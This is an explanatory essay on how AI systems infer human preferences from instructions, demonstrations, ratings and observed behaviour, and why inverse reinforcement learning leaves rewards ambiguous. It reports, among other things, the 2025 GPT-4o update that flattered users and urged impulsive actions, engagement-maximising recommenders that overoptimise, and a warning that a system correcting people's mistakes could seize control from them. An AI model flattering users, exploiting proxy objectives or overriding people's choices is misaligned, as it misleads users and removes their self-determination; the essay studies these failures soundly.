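# What AI systems can learn about human preferences, and how incomplete information limits alignment

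## What information does an AI system get about what people want?

Preference learning is the branch of artificial intelligence research that studies how a machine can work out what people want from what they say, do, choose and write. A machine that acts for someone needs this evidence because people can rarely state their wishes in full. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, the economists Ellis and Huang (2026) give the example of a traveller who tells an AI agent, a program that acts on her behalf, to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington, D.C. The agent may follow her instruction by buying a nonrefundable ticket with an extremely long layover, which she minds but never thought to forbid.

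Researchers usually represent what someone wants with a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each step or outcome. The return is the sum of the rewards over a whole course of events, usually with later rewards discounted. A policy is a rule for what an agent does in each situation. Suppose that an hour of waiting is as bad for the traveller as losing $20. One itinerary costs $1,100 and has a 3-hour layover, and another costs $950 and has a 26-hour layover. By her own standard, the more expensive ticket has a return of −1,160 and the cheaper one −1,470. An agent that looks only at price prefers the cheaper one. Price is a proxy, the objective that a system optimises in place of what people want. If the agent buys the cheaper ticket, the traveller's regret, the value she loses compared with the best available policy, is $310.

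A better search tool would not have helped her. With access to more airlines, the agent might have found a ticket that was $10 cheaper but had a two-day layover. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes this kind of failure from ordinary failures, in which a system falls short of the task its designers set. He counts fatal crashes of cars under Tesla's Autopilot as ordinary failures, which better engineering should make rarer. Recommendation software that maximises engagement, and so promotes polarising or addictive content, fails in the other way, because it does very well on its stated objective. He calls it overoptimisation when an outcome scores well on the specified objective and badly on the true one. He expects this to do more harm as AI progresses, because people will give more capable systems more important work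 and those systems will exploit the gaps between the two objectives more effectively. An agent cannot detect such a gap if the true objective appears nowhere in its inputs.

### Where the evidence comes from

Instructions are the most direct evidence of what people want, but the listener has to fill in what the speaker left out. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, discuss the order "Do not go into the water". A robot that never moves obeys it literally, but anyone who wanted the robot to stand still would have said so. A current assistant gets instructions from the user in every conversation and from its developer in a system prompt, a standing text that the model receives together with the user's words. Developers can also use training to give a model broader guidance. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes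 post-training (the stage after a model has learned from bulk text) that aims to give the models the values in a document the company calls Claude's constitution.

A demonstration is behaviour by a person from which a system infers what that person wants. For a chatbot, it is usually an example of a good answer. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how ChatGPT is trained. The company fine-tunes a pre-trained model on a broad set of ideal responses, some written by people and others by existing models, and then uses reinforcement learning to make highly rated responses more likely. OpenAI also used both sources for a later model. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure under the European Union's AI Act, reports that experienced professionals produced examples of real knowledge work and that GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6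 generated synthetic data. Examples from an older model reflect human preferences only indirectly, and they include whatever that model got wrong.

In a comparison, a person judges which of two outputs or courses of events is better. Anthropic engages crowd workers through data platforms for what it calls "preference selection", and its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference data from reinforcement learning among both the text and the images. Developers commonly use such judgements to train a reward model, which predicts how good people would find an output. They then train the assistant to score well on the reward model, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Human judgements are one of several sources of feedback used in training. OpenAI's reward signals cover correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with its written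 rules for model behaviour and whether users like the answer. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI says other models had a significant role in supervising Astra's training.

Ratings of single answers are easier to collect than comparisons, but they can mislead. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update of GPT-4o trained partly on a reward signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. Users in small trials before the launch had responded positively, while some expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI decided to launch based on the users' response. It completed the rollout on April 25 and began to reverse it on April 28. OpenAI's early assessment was that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable responses,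 and that the changes in the update had together weakened the main reward signal that limited sycophancy. Because OpenAI had changed several things at once, including the handling of memory and fresher data, its account does not isolate how much of the harm came from the user ratings.

People also reveal what they want without meaning to. Jeon and colleagues point out that a robot finding shoes in a neat row at an entrance can infer that somebody cares how they are arranged, because shoes do not line themselves up. Switching a robot off is evidence that whatever it was about to do was worse than stopping. The closest counterpart for an AI assistant is the record of how people use it. OpenAI looks at usage patterns when it tests a new model on a small number of users. Engadget's *How to stop AI companies from training on your data* reports that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot and Grok all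 train on consumer chats unless the user opts out, and that Meta gives users in the United States no way to opt out.

In its disclosure for Astra, OpenAI says it trained the model on interactions with its other products, such as ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, but not on interactions with Astra itself. Anthropic says it trained Opus 5 on interactions with both Opus 5 and its other products, where its terms and users' choices allowed, and that it may also use data from its employees' work with internal versions. Neither company says how much of this data it used as evidence of people's preferences and how much as ordinary text.

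AI systems can continue to gather information about people after training. ChatGPT, for example, has a memory feature that keeps notes on its users. Mint's *ChatGPT may know more about you than you can actually realise* describes a study of 2,050 such notes from a small sample of 80 volunteers. ChatGPT had made about 96% of the notes without an explicit request, and 52% contained what the researchers classed as psychological insights, including motivations and goals. Such indirect evidence can be useful. In Ellis and Huang's experiment with choices between lotteries, an agent given a person's past choices predicted 74% of new ones, compared with 71% for an agent given the person's written instructions.

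The largest source by volume is text that people wrote for other purposes. Reviews, complaints, advice columns and court judgments are full of statements about what people like and resent, though hardly any of their writers had an AI assistant in mind. OpenAI reports more than 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text for Astra, and Anthropic also reports more than 10 trillion for Opus 5. Both companies draw on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and on their own crawlers. Anthropic also mentions physical texts it acquired. These sources seem stable for now. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi found no meaningful differences between the training section of that newer models' system card and those of its predecessors.

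### Working backwards from a choice

All these kinds of evidence have the same structure. A person has a true objective and speaks, acts or chooses guided by it, but the system receives only the resulting data. To infer the objective, the system needs a human model, an assumption that links what people want to what they do or say. Jeon and colleagues propose a single form for this model, called reward-rational choice, which treats each piece of evidence as a choice from a set of options. The set may be explicit, as when a person sees two outputs side by side, or implicit, as when someone demonstrates a task they could have done in countless other ways. The model also needs a grounding, which translates each option into behaviour by the machine, because a reward function can score a course of events but not a sentence or the press of a button.

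| Evidence | What the person chose from | What the choice stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two courses of events on show | The course of events itself |
| Demonstration | Everything the person could have done | The behaviour itself |
| Instruction | Other instructions the person could have given | All behaviour consistent with the words |
| Off switch | Switching off, or doing nothing | Stopping on the spot, or carrying on |
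| Reward or punishment | Approval or disapproval | What the robot did, or what the person had expected it to do |
| A designer's reward function | Other reward functions the designer could have written | The behaviour each one produces in the training environment |
| State of a room | Other states the room could be in | The past actions that could have led to it |

The row on reward and punishment is relevant to the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. Jeon and colleagues cite empirical studies in which people reward and punish a machine relative to their expectations, so the same answer may earn approval from a user who expected little and disapproval from one who expected more. A system that treats each rating as an absolute score will misread both. Their list omits pre-training text, which fits the scheme poorly because it is hard to say what else the writer of a restaurant review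 might have written, or what behaviour by an assistant the review stands for.

The scheme still needs a rule for how reliably people choose well. The usual assumption is that they are Boltzmann-rational: they choose better options more often, with odds that grow exponentially in the difference in value. If G is the return of an option, the probability of choosing it is exp(βG) divided by the sum of the same expression over all the options in the set. For a comparison between A and B this reduces to

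P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(G(A) − G(B))))

The number β measures how rational the person is. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and at high β the person almost always picks the better option. At β = 1, a return difference of 1 gives a 73% chance of choosing the better option, a difference of 3 gives 95%, and no difference gives 50%. Jeon and colleagues justify the formula by supposing that the person settles for a return that is good enough. Among all patterns of choice whose average return is within a fixed distance of the best return, the Boltzmann pattern has the most entropy, so using it adds the fewest assumptions beyond that condition. A larger permitted distance means a lower β.

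The system can infer preferences from choices by combining this formula with Bayes' rule, which weights each hypothesis by how probable it made the observed choice. In the itinerary example, with money counted in hundreds of dollars and β set to 1, the system might start with two equally likely hypotheses: the traveller cares only about price, or she also counts each hour of waiting as an extra $20. She then picks the more expensive ticket with the short layover. That choice had an 18% chance under the first hypothesis and a 96% chance under the second, so the probability that she minds waiting rises from 50% to 84%. If she makes the same choice again, independently, it rises to 96%.

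Evidence from different channels combines in the same way. If the pieces are independent once the objective is fixed, the system multiplies their probabilities. In the environments that Jeon and colleagues simulated, it was best to ask for demonstrations early on, when the system knew little, and for comparisons later, to refine its estimate. OpenAI's training follows a similar order, using ideal responses before ratings. Jeon and colleagues add that a person's choice of channel may also be informative, because someone who switches a robot off has decided against correcting it or talking to it.

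### Where the information falls short

The calculation about the traveller assumes that the list of hypotheses, the set of options she had, and the value of β are all correct, and that she knew what she was choosing. Evidence about preferences can fall short in five ways, and fixing one may not help with another.

The data may fit several objectives. The traveller who twice avoided the long layover may dislike waiting, or she may dislike the airport where she would have waited. If the long wait and that airport always occur together in her options, more choices of that kind won't show which one she dislikes. Jeon and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to cross a room with a rug in it. A person compares a path over the rug with a path around it. Since both paths end at the goal, the person's answer gives information about the rug but not about the goal.

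The system's model of how people choose may be wrong. The traveller may have clicked on whatever was at the top of the page out of habit. If the system treats every click as a deliberate choice, it will mistake that habit for a preference, and more clicks will make it more confident in the mistake. A similar error can occur when the options are implicit, because the system has to guess which alternatives the person considered. Jeon and colleagues warn that a system with a misspecified model of people may infer a worse reward function than a designer could have written by hand.

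Sometimes the evaluator lacks information. If a booking page shows the price but not the layover, a traveller may approve an itinerary that she would have rejected if she had seen the full schedule. Her approval is sincere, but even a perfect model of how she chooses would have to account for what was on her screen. A user who gives a thumbs-up to a computer program without being able to read the code is in the same position.

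In other cases the person knows enough, but the AI system lacks context. The traveller bought the expensive ticket because her employer was paying, but the system only has a record of the purchase, not of who paid. It may then spend her own money just as freely when it books her next holiday. A thumbs-down without a comment also lacks context. OpenAI treats it as usually meaning that something went wrong, but it doesn't show whether the user objected to the facts, the tone or the length.

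Finally, the information may be missing because nobody supplied it. In the Washington flight example, the instruction did not mention layovers and the agent did not ask. If the traveller's earlier bookings were all direct flights, they do not show how long she would wait to save $150. The agent has no statement or choice of hers about layovers to interpret, so it can only rely on what travellers in general tend to want, or ask her before it pays.

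## How much does watching people reveal about their goals?

A program that books flights for a traveller could learn her preferences about layovers by watching her book her own flights. But even if she always chose what was best by her own standard, never by mistake or out of habit, her bookings would not be enough to determine what she wants.

Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a reward function from observed behaviour by looking for one that would make the behaviour optimal. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies the reward function and the machine looks for the policy with the highest return. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace the inverse problem back to control theory in 1964, and economists took up a version of it in the 1970s. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*,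 set it up for machine learning. They thought a machine could use it to learn a skill from an expert, and a scientist could use it to find out what objective a natural system pursues.

### Why longer observation does not settle it

Ng and Russell worked out exactly which reward functions fit an observed policy. In every state, the person's action must lead, on average, to a next state at least as valuable as the one that any other action would lead to. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the condition as

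(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a

Here R is the list of rewards, one for each state, and γ is the discount factor, a number below 1 that shrinks a reward for every step of delay. P_π and P_a contain the probabilities of moving between states under the person's policy and under action a, and I is the identity matrix. (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the person's expected return from each state.

These inequalities exclude some reward functions, but many always remain. One is R = 0, because every policy is equally good for someone who cares about nothing. Cao and colleagues let rewards depend on actions as well as states. In a task with no end, the observed policy is then also optimal for a person who gets a reward of 1 for each action that follows that policy and 0 for any other action.

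Ng and Russell call this problem degeneracy. They suggest picking the reward function under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin, which a computer can find efficiently. The margin is only a rule of thumb, though, because the traveller may have liked the two flights almost equally.

Watching for longer doesn't remove the ambiguity. Cao and colleagues study a person who takes better actions more often, but not always. After long enough, an observer knows how often she takes each action in each state. If there are 100 states with four actions in each, the reward function consists of 400 numbers. The four frequencies in a state add up to 1, so each state provides only three independent facts, or 300 across all states. That leaves 100 numbers undetermined, one per state. Cao and colleagues show that these correspond to the value the person places on being in each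 state, including whatever she expects to happen afterwards. An action can be attractive because of its immediate reward or because of where it leads, and an observer can't tell which from her behaviour in a single environment.

### Changes to the reward that leave behaviour the same

In a small example, an agent moves among three places, A, B and C, that lie in a row in a corridor. It can move only from A to B, from B to A and from B to C. Reaching C gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and the other moves give no reward. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, moving from B straight to C is worth 1. Going back to A first delays the reward by two steps and is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so the agent goes straight to C.

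Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change the behavior of an agent that always picks the best action. If the reward at C is 10, the agent compares 10 with 8.1 and still goes on. The multiplier only changes the units, like counting in cents instead of dollars. A Boltzmann-rational agent makes more mistakes when the options are closer in value, so its behavior reveals more about the scale. With β = 1, it goes on from B 55% of the time if the reward at C is 1 and 87% if the reward is 10. But an agent with β = 10 and a reward of 1 also goes on 87% of the time, so the observer can work out the scale only by already knowing β. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) deals with this by fixing the noise level at 1 and measuring rewards in the resulting units.

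Potential shaping is harder to spot. It takes any function Φ that gives each state a number, called its potential, and changes the reward for moving from state s to state s′ to

R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent's reward increases by the discounted potential of the state it enters and decreases by the potential of the state it leaves. Along any path, the amount added on entering a state cancels with the amount subtracted on leaving it one step later. Because a state that ends the episode must have a potential of zero, only the potential of the starting state remains, and that is the same for every policy. Setting Φ(B) = 5 and all other potentials to zero gives the following rewards in the corridor.

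| Move | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5 |
| B to A | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 5 = −5 |
| B to C | 1 | 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 5 = −4 |

Going on from B is now worth −4. Turning back and then going on is worth −5 + 0.9 × (4.5 − 0.9 × 4) = −4.19. The agent still goes on, and the margin is still 0.19, so even a Boltzmann-rational agent would behave exactly as before. But anyone who read the shaped rewards as the agent's likes and dislikes would conclude that it enjoys arriving at B and dislikes reaching C.

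The third kind of change matters when the outcome of an action is uncertain. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call it S′-redistribution, after the usual symbol for the next state. Suppose a bus is worth 4 to a commuter, while a train is worth 10 if it is on time and 0 if it is late. The train is on time half the time, so it is worth 5 on average and she takes it. If the two train values were swapped, the average would still be 5 and she would still take it. Her choices reveal the average but not how much she values each outcome.

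Skalse and colleagues prove that the behaviour of a Boltzmann-rational person with known β determines the reward function only up to potential shaping and S′-redistribution. A person who always picks the best action reveals less, because she never takes the other options and the observer cannot tell whether they were slightly worse or terrible. So noise in people's choices can be informative, as long as the observer knows precisely what kind of noise it is.

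### When the ambiguity matters

An observer does not always need to know the true reward function. Skalse and colleagues propose a test for whether a source of data is good enough for a particular use. The data suffice if all the reward functions that would have produced them give the same result in that use, because it then doesn't matter which one the system learns. If any two give different results, no amount of data from that source guarantees the right result.

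| What the learned reward is for | Person always picks the best action | Person is Boltzmann-rational, β known |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the best policy in the same environment | Suffices | Suffices |
| Measuring how much better one policy is than another in the same environment | Does not suffice | Suffices |
| Choosing actions with a different discount factor | Does not suffice | Does not suffice |
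| Choosing actions where the same moves have different effects | Does not suffice | Does not suffice |

Ambiguity about an expert's goals is mostly harmless when a machine only has to imitate the expert in the same environment. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) presents an algorithm whose policy performs nearly as well as the expert's, judged by the expert's own unknown reward function, even though the algorithm may never recover that function. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) accepts this for imitation but focuses on learning what a person really prefers. For that purpose, a wrong reward function is a failure even if it reproduces her behaviour.

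Van der Laan and colleagues show that a system can compare policies without knowing a person's true reward. They replace that reward with the logarithm of how often she takes each action. An action she takes 80% of the time gets a reward of −0.22, and one she takes 20% of the time gets −1.61. Taken literally, these numbers describe someone who never looks ahead and just likes some actions more than others. They still give the correct difference in value between any two policies in the environment where she was observed, because the error is the same for every policy and cancels out. A platform could use them to estimate how much a user would lose if it removed one of her options. Van der Laan and colleagues warn that the error generally doesn't cancel if the discount factor or transition probabilities change.

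### Why a learned reward can fail somewhere new

Suppose a system has learned the shaped rewards in the corridor and now plans with γ = 0.5, because its designers gave it a shorter planning horizon than the agent it watched. Going on from B to C is still worth −4, but walking back and forth between B and A forever is worth (−5 + 0.5 × 4.5) / (1 − 0.25) = −3.67. The system therefore turns back at B every time and never reaches C. With the true rewards it would have gone on, because going on is worth 1 and turning back is worth only 0.25.

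Reward shaping computed with γ = 0.9 cancels out only for an agent whose discount factor is also 0.9. In this example, the system still reaches C at any discount factor above about 0.82, but between about 0.31 and 0.82 it loses the whole reward. Tests in the original setting would not have revealed the problem, because the learned policy was perfect there.

A change in how the world works can do the same. If the commuter moves to a city where trains are on time 90% of the time, the train is worth 9 to her. A system that has learned the rewards the wrong way round values it at 1 and sends her by bus. It would assign a value of 10 to a line whose trains always run late.

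Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose an action's possible outcomes, or their probabilities, differ in the new environment. Then, for any number, some reward function fits all the data from the old environment and gives the action that number as its average reward in the new one. If enough actions change this way, the old data guarantee nothing about how the system will behave. The theorem applies, for example, to a robot trained in a simulator whose physics differs slightly from the real world's.

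The proof applies only when rewards depend on the outcome of an action as well as on the action itself. If they depend only on the state and the action, S′-redistribution cannot change them, although potential shaping still can. The theorem also shows only that bad reward functions can fit the data. Whether a learning algorithm would pick one depends on which kinds of function it is biased towards, so the theorem does not establish how often transfer fails in practice.

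Economists call a version of this worry the Lucas critique. In 1976, Robert Lucas argued that people's decision rules change when policy changes, so a model fitted to behaviour under the old policy may mispredict behaviour under the new one. Cao and colleagues cite him to explain why finding some reward function that reproduces behaviour is often not enough.

### Watching in more than one environment

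If the trouble comes from watching in only one setting, an observer can watch in several. Amin and Singh illustrate this with a grid of squares in which an agent always takes the shortest route to a square x. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps another square, y, is also rewarding but less so, and the agent passes through it whenever that adds no steps. The same routes fit both explanations, but the observer can distinguish them by moving the walls. In one new layout, the agent's route shows that it values y. In another, where x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most four, the agent goes to y, which indicates how much it values y compared with x.

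They also show that a few environments could be enough if the experimenter could rearrange the world at will. The experimenter first pairs up the states and lets the agent stay in one or switch to the other. Each round eliminates half of the candidates for the best state, and a similar search finds the worst. Then, in each remaining state, the agent chooses between staying there for certain and taking a gamble between the best and worst states. The experimenter adjusts the odds until the agent is indifferent, which measures how good the state is on a scale from 0 to 1. For 1,000 states, it takes about ten environments to find the best state, another ten to find the worst, and seven to measure all the others to within 1%.

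This still leaves open the choice of units and zero point, which Amin and Singh consider superficial, and the possibility that the agent cares about nothing, which no experiment can exclude. They concede that nobody has such power over an agent's surroundings. Experimenters can rebuild a mouse's maze or ask a driver to cross different terrain, but they can't make a single step lead from one place to another far away.

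Amin and Singh therefore also tested a restricted version, in which a simulated agent moved through a 10 × 10 maze and the experimenter could only add or remove walls. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. They tried to infer these rewards from the agent's behavior in a single maze, using 100 random mazes and several settings. Even the best combination of maze and settings gave an error above 5, half the full scale, for at least one square. They propose instead choosing each new maze to eliminate as many of the remaining reward functions as possible in the worst case. Amin and Singh prove that this needs only slightly more mazes than the best possible plan, and report that it identifies the rewards well.

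Cao and colleagues show that observing behaviour in two environments can be enough to identify a reward function. They assume two agents with the same reward function but different discount factors, or different effects of their actions. Each agent's behaviour alone determines the rewards except for one unknown number per state. The same rewards must explain both agents' behaviour, which gives an equation for every combination of state and action. If the actions have sufficiently varied effects, these equations determine the reward function up to an added constant. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland et al., 2022) studies when the reward function can be identified from two and three experts, including two who differ only in their discount factors.

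The corridor shows why the proviso about varied effects matters. An agent with γ = 0.5 and the true goal goes on to C, which rules out the shaped rewards in the table. But rewards of 1.4 for A to B, −1.45 for B to A and 0 for B to C fit both agents. They make going on better than turning back by 0.19 at γ = 0.9 and by 0.75 at γ = 0.5, the same margins as the true rewards. The corridor has three unknown rewards, but the agent has a choice in only one place, so each discount factor gives one equation. An observer would need a third discount factor, and would have to see choices noisy enough to reveal the margins.

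These results are hard to apply to people because they assume that preferences stay the same when patience or the environment changes. Two people who differ in patience probably also differ in what they like, and the same person may want different things at home and at work. Cao and colleagues add that if the two environments are too alike, small errors in measuring behaviour can become large errors in the inferred rewards. Another option is to combine demonstrations with a different kind of evidence, such as people's comparisons between outcomes. Skalse and colleagues prove that two sources together rule out more possible rewards than either does alone, provided each reveals something the other doesn't. However, they find that most sources leave similar ambiguities in a single environment, so they also recommend collecting data from several environments.

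### What a room reveals

People also leave evidence of their preferences in their surroundings, which a robot can use even if it never saw them act. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah et al., 2019) points out that a robot arriving in a home finds it already arranged the way its occupants want. In the paper's example, Alice has been walking around a room containing vases, and none are broken. Relatively few routes through the room would have left them all intact, so she probably cares about them. A robot that found a neat row of shoes at an entrance could reason in the same way.

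The robot does not know what Alice did, so the method considers every history that could have produced the room's current state. For each candidate reward function, it adds up the probabilities of those histories, and it favours the candidates that make the current state likely. Suppose Alice crosses the room once a day and has two equally short routes, one of which would knock over a vase. If she doesn't care about the vase, it has a 1 in 32 chance of surviving five days. If she does care, it always survives. A robot that initially gives both possibilities equal probability should now be 97% confident that she cares. If she had moved in yesterday and crossed the room only once, it should be 67% confident.

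This calculation requires the robot to model how Alice chooses, how her actions affect the room, how long she has been there and what the room was like when she arrived. An intact vase is weak evidence if it stands in a corner where nobody walks, because it would have survived anyway. The assumed history may also be wrong, for example if Alice bought the vase this morning.

Shah and colleagues tested their algorithm, RLSP, in simple simulated environments that they describe as a proof of concept. They used it to avoid side effects, such as breaking a vase on the way to a goal the designer had specified. They also used it to infer preferences that required the robot to act. The present state helps most with avoiding side effects, because careless action is more likely to spoil an arrangement somebody made on purpose than to improve it. For the same reason, doing nothing is often a sensible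 default.

However, people keep improving their surroundings, so the present state may be only partway to what they want. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes such a setting in the video game Minecraft. A human player with a particular city in mind builds for a long time before an AI agent might join. Without the agent, the player would keep bringing the world closer to that city. A half-finished wall shows that somebody wanted a wall there, but an agent that preserved everything as it was would leave the wall unfinished.

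## Can a system tell a preference from a mistake?

The player who left the wall half finished in Minecraft may have put it in the wrong place, in which case an agent that completed it would make the mistake worse. The inferences so far relied on the assumption that people choose what is best for them or make random mistakes at a known rate. But people also make systematic mistakes because they forget things, plan too few steps ahead and hold false beliefs. A system that watches them has to infer both what they want and how they choose actions to get it.

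### Any goal fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call the second unknown a planner, a rule that takes a reward function and returns a policy. The planner contains all of a person's skill, ignorance and bias. If her planner is p and her reward function is R, her behaviour is p(R). An observer sees only p(R) and has to infer both p and R from it.

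Armstrong and Mindermann assume an observer that already knows what a person would do in every possible situation. Even this observer can't narrow down her reward function at all, because for any reward function, there is a planner that ignores it and still produces the observed behaviour. Watching a person in more environments helps when she acts optimally, but it doesn't remove this ambiguity.

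Suppose a woman comes to two doors, the left one leading to a café and the right one to a library, and she goes left. She may have wanted coffee, or she may have wanted the library and misread the sign. Three stranger explanations also fit her choice.

| Planner | Reward for left | Reward for right | What a machine that maximises this reward would do for her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: goes left whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Open either door |
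| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 | 0 | Open the left door |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 | 0 | Open the right door |

All three versions extend to her whole life. The greedy version rewards whatever she does, so she never makes a mistake, while in the anti-greedy version everything she does is a mistake.

Bayes' rule doesn't help by itself. To work out how probable her behaviour is under a given reward function, a system has to add up the probabilities under every planner she might have, weighted by how likely each planner is:

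P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p)

Here π is her behaviour, and the sum runs over all planners p. Her behaviour doesn't supply the weights P(p). Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to the philosopher David Hume's claim that you can't derive what ought to be from what is without an extra assumption.

The possible cost is large. Suppose a machine has to choose a door for her, and each door may be worth anything from −1 to 1. The greatest possible regret is 2, when the machine picks a door worth −1 and the other is worth 1. A machine that always goes left risks all of that. One that tosses a coin has an expected regret of at most 1, and no other policy has a better worst case. Armstrong and Mindermann take the general rule from work by Everitt and colleagues on corrupted reward signals. For any policy π that the machine follows,

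max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R)

Under some reward function, the machine's regret is at least half of the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward function. The machine's observations can't rule out that reward function, because every reward function fits them. The bound describes only the worst case, not how likely it is.

### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

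When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann ask whether this principle would pick out the right planner and reward function. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of an object.

No pair that fits the woman's behaviour can be much simpler than the behaviour itself, because applying the planner to the reward function produces the behaviour. The three degenerate pairs come close to that minimum. Adding a few lines to a program for her behaviour turns it into a planner that does the same thing whatever the reward is, or into a reward function that gives 1 for doing that and 0 for anything else. The greedy planner needs little more than a loop that finds the largest number. Reversing the signs of a planner and its reward function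 also takes only a few lines, and the reversed pair always produces the same behaviour as the original. So the pair that people would consider correct has a counterpart of about the same complexity with the opposite reward function.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the correct pair is more complex than the degenerate ones, partly because human error is so detailed. In an experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A record of people's behaviour includes such effects, but it doesn't separate what the person wanted in each choice from how she went wrong.

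People also disagree about that division. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another, people disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. A correct pair would have to include an answer to each of these questions, and each answer adds information that the behaviour lacks.

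The argument depends on the choice of programming language. Someone could design a language that gives the correct pair the one-character name "0" and makes all other pairs extremely long. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore assume a "reasonable" language, in which the operations that build the degenerate pairs add at most a small constant to a program's length. They leave it to intuition how small the constant must be. The result about the degenerate pairs follows almost immediately from this definition, so much of the dispute is about whether the definition is fair. In its favour, the operations are short in ordinary programming languages.

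Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't seem to help. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that the problem remains if the measure also counts a program's running time. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude the three pairs in the table, but it would still allow mixtures, such as a person who is indifferent in half of all situations and greedy in the rest.

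The conjecture could be wrong, because the shortest program for a person's behaviour may be a description of what she wants and how she thinks, much as the law of gravity and some starting positions give the shortest description of how the planets move. Occam's razor might then favour the correct pair, but only slightly, since the degenerate pairs could contain the same program with a small wrapper around it. That small difference could be decisive for a learner that halves an explanation's weight for every extra bit, because a 20-bit wrapper would reduce the weight to about a millionth. However, a different programming language could easily add or remove 20 bits, so the learner's conclusion about what she wants would depend on an arbitrary choice of language.

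### What people assume about one another

People distinguish mistakes from preferences all the time. When a chess champion has been winning for 20 years, people conclude that the champion wants to win. The games also fit the theory that the champion wants to lose and picks the wrong move whenever it matters, but nobody believes this. The champion would need great skill at finding winning moves to fail so reliably, and most people assume that such skill serves a person's goals.

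Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions like this one normative. These assumptions are beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and they can't be learned from observation alone. Since people's judgements of one another often agree, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share many of these assumptions. They hope that, given a few minimal assumptions, a system could infer the rest from enough data.

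A system's normative assumption can be as simple as that people get what they want more often than they would by acting at random. This excludes the anti-greedy explanation of the woman at the doors. It also excludes the indifferent one, because nothing she does can beat random behaviour if every reward is zero. The greedy explanation remains. To exclude it, the system might also assume that people care where a door leads and sometimes misread signs.

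Economists often make the simple assumption that people's choices reveal what they prefer. Armstrong and Mindermann consider this acceptable in many cases, but they point out that someone who misses a goal within her reach did not necessarily want to miss it. A language model may learn the less crude assumptions that people share without anyone having to spell them out, because novels, diaries and apologies are full of remarks that somebody acted in haste or regretted a purchase.

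Another possibility is to examine the person's internal reasoning. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house. She wants either to win money or to flatter Bob by letting him win, and in this hand the two goals are exact opposites. She calls his bet. If she worked out from the cards that she would probably win, she wants the money. If she ignored the cards and judged from Bob's confidence that she would probably lose, she wants Bob to win. Someone who could read her reasoning as a computer program could tell the two apart, provided that a variable labelled "chance of winning" really stood for that. Brains have no such labels, so an observer would first have to work out what each part of Alice's brain represents.

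The distinction matters even more when a system can influence the person it learns from. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a system that shows people manipulative advertisements and then concludes from their purchases that they like the products. To avoid this error, the system has to recognise that the advertisements changed what people did without changing what they wanted. But a system that recognises people's mistakes has a reason to correct those mistakes by force. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that a robot serving an irrational person's preferences as well as possible would take control away from her. Their formal model of planners and rewards gives no weight to self-determination.

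### Human models that are only slightly wrong

In practice, designers build in a model of how people choose and hope that it is close enough. They usually choose Boltzmann rationality, which treats each error as independent of the others. Suppose a woman wants to take the stairs to her office but takes the lift every morning out of habit. A system that sets β to 1 considers two possibilities, that the stairs are better for her by 1 or that the lift is. Each ride is 2.7 times as probable if she prefers the lift, so after ten mornings the system's odds are about 22,000 to 1 that she does. If all ten rides come from one habit, they are closer to a single piece of evidence, and the odds should be nearer 2.7 to 1.

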